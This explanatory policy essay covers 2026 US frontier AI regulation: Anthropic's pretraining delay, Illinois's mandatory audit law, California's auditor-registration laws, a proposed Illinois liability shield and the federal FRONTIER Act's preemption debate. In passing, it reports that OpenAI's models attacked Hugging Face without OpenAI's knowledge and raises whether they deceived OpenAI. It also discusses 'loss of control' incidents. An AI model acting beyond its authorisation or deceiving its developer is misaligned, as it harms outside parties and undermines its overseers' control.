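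By November this was no longer a remote possibility. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI itself was much of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The RSP's measure covers AI capabilities as a whole and uses a different baseline, but the two are close enough that the exact wording of the threshold, which Anthropic writes itself, could decide whether a promise to delay applies.

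### The delay announced in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. He said the delay of at least six weeks was not a response to any incident, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

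Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The old policy would have required these kinds of security improvements at its higher thresholds, though Anthropic has not claimed to meet ASL-4.

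Anthropic did all this without a federal frontier safety law or a commitment that forced it to. That counts against the simplest reading of its February argument, that a company gains nothing by slowing down alone. Evidently Anthropic thought the direct reduction in risk justified a six-week delay. The delay is still compatible with a more careful reading, because six weeks is far shorter than the years that Karnofsky feared. The chance of new rules may also have risen after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Amodei published proposals for legislation in the same essay, so he was using the delay to make a political case, much as Anthropic had intended in its 2023 policy.

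He still rejected a full stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He described six weeks as substantial because he estimated that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have the "significant lead" that would require it to delay under the RSP.

Amodei wants every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic is trying out a wait of only 14 days on its own. Version 3.0 of its safety policy likewise combines a modest plan for the company with a stricter recommendation for everyone.

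Amodei said that the postponed launches had led to "costly delays". Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, though other news may have moved the price, including rumours of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some AI safety advocates were not reassured by the company's conduct. Nolan reports that several prominent researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that shortly before the debut a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

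The difference between a voluntary pause and a commitment to pause would matter most if the new model were not secure enough by January. Suppose Anthropic's engineers want three more months to secure it, and a competitor is about to release a better model. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied, but it decides what would satisfy it and can change its mind without breaking a promise. If it had committed to a named security standard, employees could check the model's protection against that standard and report a breach, and the company would have to explain why if it went ahead anyway.

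If Anthropic committed to stopping at a certain threshold, a government could also prepare rules for that moment, and a competitor could promise to stop at the same point. They can't plan this way for a pause that Anthropic announces when it is ready. But a voluntary pause can come before anyone has defined the right threshold. The November delay did, since the company already had the ASL-3 security that version 2.2 specified in detail, and ASL-4 had never been more than an outline.

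## Illinois and California: laws on outside audits of AI developers

Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to end its pause, and OpenAI interpreted its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to follow their published frameworks, but neither law provides for outside inspectors to check that they do. On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. In September, California adopted two laws on who may audit AI companies, but they don't require any company to hire an auditor.

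### What an audit adds to a published framework

When a developer publishes a safety framework, the public learns what it plans to do, but usually only its own staff know whether it follows the plan. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for four weeks before release, then tests one for only two. It has broken SB 53, but readers of its transparency report may never notice, because the report needs only a summary of the results. The attorney general might find out from a whistleblower, or from an investigation after something has gone wrong. An auditor would routinely ask for the testing records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes auditing as a step from transparency to independent verification.

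The developer would pass this kind of check, a compliance audit, if it had promised only two weeks of testing. Someone would have to evaluate the model and its safeguards directly to learn whether two weeks is enough or whether the model is dangerous.

Ambiguous promises would also remain a problem even with outside audits. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had to work from public documents. An auditor could have established which safeguards OpenAI had in place, but would still have had to decide what OpenAI's unclear sentence required.

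### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 on May 27 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Most of the bill follows what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a common template. Its whistleblower protections come from California, while its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its requirement to register with the state come from New York. Its computation and revenue thresholds match those in both states. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, need an auditor.

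Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed its framework, published its transparency reports, sent the state its summaries of internal risk, and avoided misleading statements about these matters. The auditor must describe any material deviation and the reason for it. The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

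The duty to report incidents is in a different part of the law, so the audit does not cover it directly. An auditor could still examine incident reporting indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards are easier to apply to a company's accounts than to its tests for biological weapons risk.

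Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The law doesn't mention access to the models. A developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict what they copy or write down. These precautions make sense for material that a foreign government would like to steal, but limits on note-taking make it harder for auditors to notice inconsistencies between test records.

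Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even when these officials ask to see the report, the developer may redact it to protect things like trade secrets and security. This is a strange restriction on the attorney general, the only official who can enforce the law. The attorney general could presumably seek the full version in a lawsuit, and the developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

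A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, but the conduct it describes may be, since failing to follow the framework carries the same penalties. The audit would give the attorney general a documented case to start from. SB 53 had already given developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and the audit requirement adds to it.

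The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that first qualifies as large after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The law sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until 2029.

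Illinois also sets a stricter condition than California for accepting federal rules in place of its own. Under SB 53, California can accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires comparable outside audits, so a federal reporting rule alone would not exempt developers from the audit.

Illinois did accept the industry's argument for uniform rules in one respect. The law bars Chicago and other local governments from regulating frontier models.

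### The liability shield that OpenAI supported

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of one of California's own audit bills. The main technology trade groups are not known to have taken a position on SB 315. The two companies had been on opposite sides of another Illinois bill a few weeks before the legislature passed SB 315.

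State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly), would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a transparency report and a safety protocol, and follow the protocol. A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would still have been liable.

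A reckless company knows about a serious danger and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent one is only careless. Suppose a developer carelessly omits a standard biological test that its protocol never mentioned, and a terrorist uses the model to kill 200 people. The families could ordinarily sue and try to prove negligence, but under the shield they would lose unless they could prove recklessness. If the same mistake had killed 50 people and injured nobody else, the bill would not have protected the developer.

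The bill would have required little of a developer in return for immunity. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of its tests, thresholds and safeguards, and the bill set no minimum for any of them. A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. OpenAI could therefore have argued that complying with California's SB 53, which it had to do anyway, gave it immunity in Illinois.

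As written, the bill gave developers less reason to investigate risks, because it is hard to prove that a company recklessly ignored a danger it never looked into. A defender of the bill could say that immunity would reward companies for publishing their protocols and following them, and that a company should not go bankrupt because a terrorist misused its product. The argument would be stronger if the bill required the protocols to be good.

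OpenAI backed SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. Fortune (2026) reported that Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", though "all" is an overstatement because the bill kept liability for recklessness. Anthropic was supporting a rival plan with enforceable safety rules and outside audits, according to Hoodline's *Springfield Showdown OpenAI Anthropic Brawl Over Illinois AI Shield Law* (2026). Its opposition was consistent with its 2024 proposal that developers with poor safety protocols should share liability for a catastrophe.

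SB 315 contains no liability shield and doesn't change existing rights to sue. OpenAI's support for it shows that the company could accept an audit without getting immunity in return, but not which of the two laws it would have preferred.

Anthropic was warier of audits in 2024, when it objected to the state rules for auditors in SB 1047. SB 315 gives no agency the power to set such rules, which may have made the bill easier for Anthropic to support. But Anthropic also seems to want more regulation than it did then. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California committee's analysis, Amodei called for much more than Illinois requires. He proposed mandatory outside testing of frontier models and a power to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones, similar to aircraft safety regulation.

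### California's rules for auditors

California considered requiring compliance audits before Illinois did. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill. They also took audits out of bills on companion chatbots and healthcare AI. By July 2026, California had not enacted any bill requiring independent audits of AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

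The committee thought trade groups had supplied a possible explanation. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA had opposed AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, in a letter that called the existing supply of such auditors "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, common standards, a duty of confidentiality, and legal responsibility for misconduct. These were reasonable requests, because a bad auditor could leak model weights or reassure the public about a company it had barely examined. But objecting to the shortage of auditors can also delay audits indefinitely, because few people will train as AI auditors while no law requires anyone to hire them.

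Newsom signed AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813, on September 9. Together they try to create the profession first.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New duties fall on | Large frontier developers | A state agency, and auditors that seek its approval | Anyone selling the audits it covers |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year | No | No |
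| Consequence | Penalties for skipping the audit | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit over harm | Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration |
| Key date | Audit duty starts January 1, 2028 | Criteria for auditors due by January 1, 2028 | Registration required from January 1, 2029 |

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations", meaning those with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider each auditor's technical staff, methods and independence, and set out how it would suspend an auditor for misconduct or poor security. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

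The law expressly states that no developer has to use one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer might still pay for an audit because it could help in a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

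This protection is far weaker than the shield in SB 3444. Even if a developer shows that it hired a qualified auditor, the court can still find that it was careless. The clause mentions only whether the developer had an audit, not whether it passed. A claimant would presumably want the court to see the findings too, so an audit that identified a danger the developer then ignored could hurt the developer's case more than having no audit.

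The June version of the bill would have created a seven-member AI standards and safety commission, with a minimum standard for compliance with state law and a higher "advanced" standard for companies that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for everything from healthcare to transport. The bill passed without the commission or either standard, although Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that the law created the commission. The agency will now judge auditors partly by standards that other bodies have written. California therefore gave up a chance to define how safe an AI system should be, which a compliance audit does not do.

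**AB 1405** regulates auditors more strictly. From 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit it covers must be on a public registry. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer a case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some requirements because they already have their own regulator. This exemption could give large accounting firms an advantage over small groups that specialise in AI safety.

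Lawmakers weakened the conflict-of-interest rules in AB 1405 before passing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only during the audit, so they could start job negotiations as soon as it ends. It also bars them from auditing when a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin.

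If the trade groups' objection about unqualified auditors was sincere, they will probably put up less resistance to a future California bill requiring audits once the registry is running.

### Whether company support is a sign of capture

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both California bills. Gizmodo noted this when Newsom presented the laws as a response to fears about AI. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* had made a similar point about SB 53, which Meta also praised. Critics of such laws suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. They say that leading companies support rules they already meet, and that those rules then burden their rivals.

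The California laws fit only the first part. They require nothing of developers, so OpenAI and Anthropic gave up almost nothing by supporting them, and OpenAI announced its support only hours before Newsom signed. But the laws don't burden the companies' rivals either. The Illinois law is a better test because its audit is mandatory.

The $500 million revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost of an audit, even if they train very large models, but it helps mid-sized competitors less. If an audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company just above the threshold and 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion. Auditing the smaller company should be cheaper, but probably not a hundred times cheaper, so the law could slightly favour the biggest developers over those just above the threshold. Illinois could have avoided most of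 this effect by raising the threshold, or by charging all large developers in proportion to their revenue and using the money to pay the auditors.

Anthropic's safety policy already included a yearly outside check on whether the company had followed its own procedures, and Anthropic has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Illinois's SB 315 therefore requires less change from Anthropic than from a competitor with no such arrangements, which is consistent with the charge of regulatory capture. But the law also adds to Anthropic's obligations. The company cannot cancel the audit if the findings become inconvenient, it must publish the report, and an auditor's finding that it broke its own framework could lead to a penalty. Support for SB 315 is therefore better evidence of a willingness to accept regulation than support for SB 53 was, although the companies will not be subject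 to the audit until 2028.

In Illinois, developers choose and pay their own auditors. California also lets a developer pay the organisation that assesses it, at market rates. Both states ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still worry that a harsh report will lose it next year's contract. Illinois doesn't stop a developer from changing auditors every year until it finds a lenient one. Financial auditing has a similar conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company.

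The regulatory framework Anthropic published in June 2026, which the California committee quotes, was stricter on this point. It suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Evaluators would also have access to the company's most capable models and could publicly disagree with its risk assessment. A company that only wanted a friendly auditor would have had little reason to propose this. It is still a proposal, though, and Anthropic supported SB 315 without it.

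The capture argument also does not easily explain who opposed these rules. CCIA's members, such as Amazon and Google, could afford an auditor far more easily than a start-up. If audits were mainly a way for rich companies to hurt poorer ones, CCIA should have welcomed them, but it joined the letter against AB 1405. SB 3444 fits a different suspicion better, because it would have moved the cost of a disaster from developers to the victims. It would not have burdened OpenAI's rivals, since they could have claimed the same immunity.

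The companies can concede that they support rules they already follow, and reply that they do so because a competitor that doesn't follow them can save time and money. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for backing SB 53, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. If one developer spends four weeks testing a model and its competitor spends one, the competitor gets to market three weeks earlier. A testing requirement that applied to both would remove that advantage. A rule can therefore burden a careless rival and also serve the public, so rivals' dislike of it doesn't settle whether the rule is regulatory capture.

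SB 315 only partly supports this reply. It stops a competitor from promising four weeks of testing and doing one, because the auditor would find out, but the competitor can still promise only one week. The law therefore does more to make developers equally honest than equally safe. Only a minimum standard, such as the mandatory testing that Amodei wants, would stop a company from gaining an advantage by promising less.

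A minimum standard would also make regulatory capture a more serious concern. Like a licence, it could shut out new competitors, and large companies would have the money and staff to influence how a regulator writes the tests. The public therefore has the most reason to ask who designed the rules that would best support the companies' argument about common duties.

### Connecticut's SB 5

On May 7, 2026, the technology trade group CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, an AI bill, warning that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast. Lamont signed the bill on May 27.

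In 2025, an earlier AI bill passed the state Senate but failed after Governor Lamont threatened to veto it because he thought it could hamper innovation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains that the new bill replaced a single set of rules for high-risk AI with narrower duties. Concern about business costs therefore still shaped the law, even though CCIA didn't get the veto it wanted.

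SB 5 deals mostly with how businesses use AI. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) lists rules on companion chatbots, hiring software and labels for AI-generated content, with start dates between October 2026 and January 2028. Employers that introduce AI tools for employment decisions from October 2027 will have to tell workers and applicants what personal data the tools use and where it comes from, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026). Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that the employment rules require notice but no risk assessments, and avoid the term "algorithmic discrimination", which had caused trouble in Colorado.

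The chatbot rules are much tougher. Users, or the parents of child users, can sue for damages, including punitive damages, within three years of a violation. DLA Piper (2026) writes that Connecticut may have the country's most restrictive law of this kind, and compares its rules for children to a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025.

Connecticut's law directly addresses frontier safety only by protecting whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). It doesn't require audits of safety frameworks.

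Because of these differences, SB 5 is a limited guide for other states considering frontier laws. Parents and job applicants can easily see why a chatbot or a hiring tool matters to them, which removes some of the political risk of ignoring a trade group. Few voters would notice if a governor dropped a requirement to audit OpenAI's safety framework. CCIA's complaint about fragmented rules was also stronger against Connecticut's rules on hiring software than it would have been against SB 315, which largely matches California's law.

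## The federal AI safety bills that have not become law

On July 23, 2026, seventeen days after Illinois adopted its audit law, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require audits of frontier developers nationwide and stop states from requiring their own. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would replace the state rules with a federal standard. By early December it had not become law, and Trahan was rewriting its section on state laws without Obernolte's agreement.

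### Mandatory testing, and a framework without a safety standard

Members of both houses have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One of the most demanding is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican who had opposed the moratorium, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would have the Energy Department test the most advanced models and would ban developers from releasing a model unless they took part in the testing. A developer that released one anyway would pay at least $1 million a day.

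The bill requires developers to cooperate with government tests but not to pass them, so a developer could cooperate fully and then release a dangerous model. The government would still know about the danger from its own testing. No state law provides for such tests, since the states rely on what developers and their auditors report.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation, as Trump had ordered in December. It covered children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). These subjects have little to do with biological weapons, cyberattacks or models escaping their developers' control.

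The framework did address state laws on those risks, recommending that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers when someone else uses their product to break the law, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, and local authorities would still decide where data centres go. But California could no longer require a developer to follow a safety framework while training a model, and the White House proposed no federal requirement to replace it.

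Some Republican states' laws were at risk too. Texas bans developing AI that encourages people to kill themselves, and a law professor told AP that a statute based on the framework could override parts of the state's AI code.

House Republican leaders immediately endorsed the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the FTC, saw it as an attempt to win more supporters by addressing the disputes most likely to block a bill. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said it lacked "strong accountability for AI companies". Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the removal of the 2025 moratorium, called it a roadmap. A draft bill from her office also contains a preemption section, consistent with her earlier position that Congress could override state laws once it had its own protections to offer.

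### The June draft and its three-year limit

On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law and given it $300 million over three years.

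In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models, though not how people use them. Both the federal duties and the limit on the states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The limit on the states went well beyond catastrophic risk. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said the limit would cover a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content.

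The three-year expiry was a real concession, because it would have forced Congress to look at the evidence again and given companies a reason to keep negotiating. But three years is a long time to stop states from responding to new risks. Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy less than three years after publishing it. In a letter opposing the freeze, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast.

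Labour unions and safety groups also objected. The president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, rejected "any attempt to tie the hands of states", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First and leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the freeze a "generational mistake". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

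### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The frontier safety rules became a separate bill in July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
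| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

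Because the bill counts spending, it would cover some companies that the state laws miss. The start-up described earlier, which spends $1 billion on training but earns only $100 million a year, would be a large developer under this bill. But a company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years would not have to undergo the federal audit, while Illinois would require one.

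The Commerce Department could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This goes further than SB 53, which lets a company choose its own safeguards. The strictness of the requirements would depend on this official, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for regulation. If his appointee wrote weak requirements and states could not add stronger ones, weak rules would apply nationwide.

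A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. Much of this provision matches the Illinois law word for word, including the rules on conflicts of interest and the limits a developer can put on note-taking.

A very large developer would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. At least every six months, this organisation would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes to a bad report before the government saw it. The developer would pay the organisation's fees, but the organisation would still have a reason to be strict. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

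The bill's standard is looser than it sounds. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits, with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, could pass because the expected loss is $10 billion, even though many people would refuse a 1 percent chance of a disaster that size. The bill also doesn't specify whether the developer's own profits count as benefits.

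If the organisation found the safeguards inadequate, it would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to explain what it had done or planned to do. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would specify when a correction becomes mandatory.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If someone's life is in imminent danger, developers would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. These deadlines resemble New York's, but the list of incidents is broader. "Loss of control" of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorised access to its weights.

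The change would have mattered in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge. The attack may have been reportable under SB 53 only if the models had deceived OpenAI. To avoid reporting it under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have to argue that it had not lost control of the models. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could make that argument, but it would have a much harder case than under SB 53.

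Developers that broke these rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation under SB 53. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, but their cases would have to wait if the US attorney general brought one.

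The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a developer from training, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the state frontier laws gives an official this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable each time on a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

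The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A court could not normally review the order until it became final, though it could hear a claim that the power to issue it was unconstitutional. For a company about to release its main product, even 45 days could be expensive. But the harm the order is meant to prevent could easily happen before a court case ended.

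### Section 9(b) and the savings clauses

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, or incident reporting. These areas cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Unlike the June draft, the bill has no expiry date.

Under four savings clauses, states could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchase and use of AI. California's nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue because it relies on a general law. According to Keith, Representative Doug Fiefia plans to bring back Utah's HB 286 next session. The bill's child protection plan fits a savings clause, but its safety plan and incident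 reports fall within the barred areas.

Whistleblower protections seem to fall outside Section 9(b). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft included federal whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act has none, so California could probably keep its own.

The bill also displaces state rules for developers it doesn't regulate. Its duties apply only to companies that train models above 10^26 operations, but Section 9(b) protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a laboratory trained a specialised biology model with 10^24 operations, the bill would require nothing of it, but could bar a state from making it disclose the results of its tests for weapons risks. The clause would also stop California from requiring disclosures, audits or incident reports to address the risks of small, specialised models, a concern Newsom raised when he vetoed SB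 1047. Sponsors could fix this by limiting preemption to the developers the federal duties cover.

Another problem is that "new" could mean any obligation that a state adds to the federal ones, or only those that a state creates after the federal law passes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office supports the broader meaning, since it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. So does the ban on "enforcing" as well as "adopting" laws. But a court would start with the text, and a state could reasonably argue that an obligation dating from 2025 is not new in 2027. The presumption against preemption might help the state, though perhaps not against an express clause like this one.

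### Trahan's floor version, and three state duties

On November 19, two weeks after the election, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more than the federal law does. She has not published the full text.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance the bill without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. His reluctance is understandable. In July he agreed to audits, an emergency power and a new federal regulator in a bill that would also have given companies a single set of rules. If the federal law set only a floor, companies would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state ones.

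Three existing kinds of state duty show how the versions differ, assuming that Trahan keeps the federal duties in the July bill.

| State duty | July version, if it covers existing laws | July version, if "new" means later laws only | Floor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within 15 days (California) | Void | Stands, but companies must also meet the federal 72 hours | Gives way to the federal 72 hours |
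| Report incidents within 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | Void | Stands | Unclear, because it is as strict as the federal deadline but not stricter |
| Hire an auditor every year (Illinois) | Void | Probably stands | Unclear; stricter for some companies |

The 15-day duty matters least because all three versions would require a developer to report to the federal government within 72 hours. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether California gets a separate report and can punish a company for not sending it.

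New York's 72-hour incident-reporting duty depends on whether "more protective" includes "equally protective". It may also depend on which incidents each law covers, since New York's rule would be stricter for any event the federal law left out, even with the same deadline. Politico reports that Trahan is expanding the federal incident rules, so New York's might turn out to be weaker.

The annual audit is the hardest case. For a company covered by both laws, the Illinois audit is nearly identical to the federal one, but Illinois would also cover the company described earlier that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI. If courts compare the laws company by company, Illinois could still audit that company. If they compare the whole statutes, they might find the Illinois law weaker because it has no licensed assessments or emergency orders. Broadband Breakfast asked who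 would decide which law is more protective, and the answer could matter as much as the definition.

It is also unclear whether the audit duty would count as "new" in the narrow sense. Illinois passed its law in 2026, but the duty doesn't start until January 2028. If Congress passed the July version in 2027, a developer could argue that the duty was new because nobody had yet had to meet it.

The July and floor versions differ most clearly on future laws. If New York shortened its deadline to 24 hours in 2028, the July version would void the change under either meaning of "new", while the floor version would allow it.

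### Why none of these bills has passed

Public opinion is not the main obstacle to passing a federal AI safety bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But general support for regulation doesn't help Congress decide whether federal law should set minimum standards that states can exceed or limit how strict state laws can be.

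The Senate's 60-vote rule usually lets either party block the other's version. Democrats are unlikely to vote for limits on state laws that come with few federal duties, and Republicans are unlikely to accept strong duties unless the bill also limits the states. The July bill was meant to win votes from both parties, but Trahan's revision drops the part that was most valuable to Republicans and technology companies.

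Committee review causes further delay. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, because its subjects ranged from classroom lessons to cybersecurity. Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and in July the House Science Committee passed bills containing most of the package. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", according to Saxena.

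LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's primary referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and a second referral to the Science Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the separate parts of the package could be combined for a floor vote in December. Splitting the package let the easier parts advance, but it also left the frontier bill without popular measures, such as teacher training grants, that might have helped it advance too.

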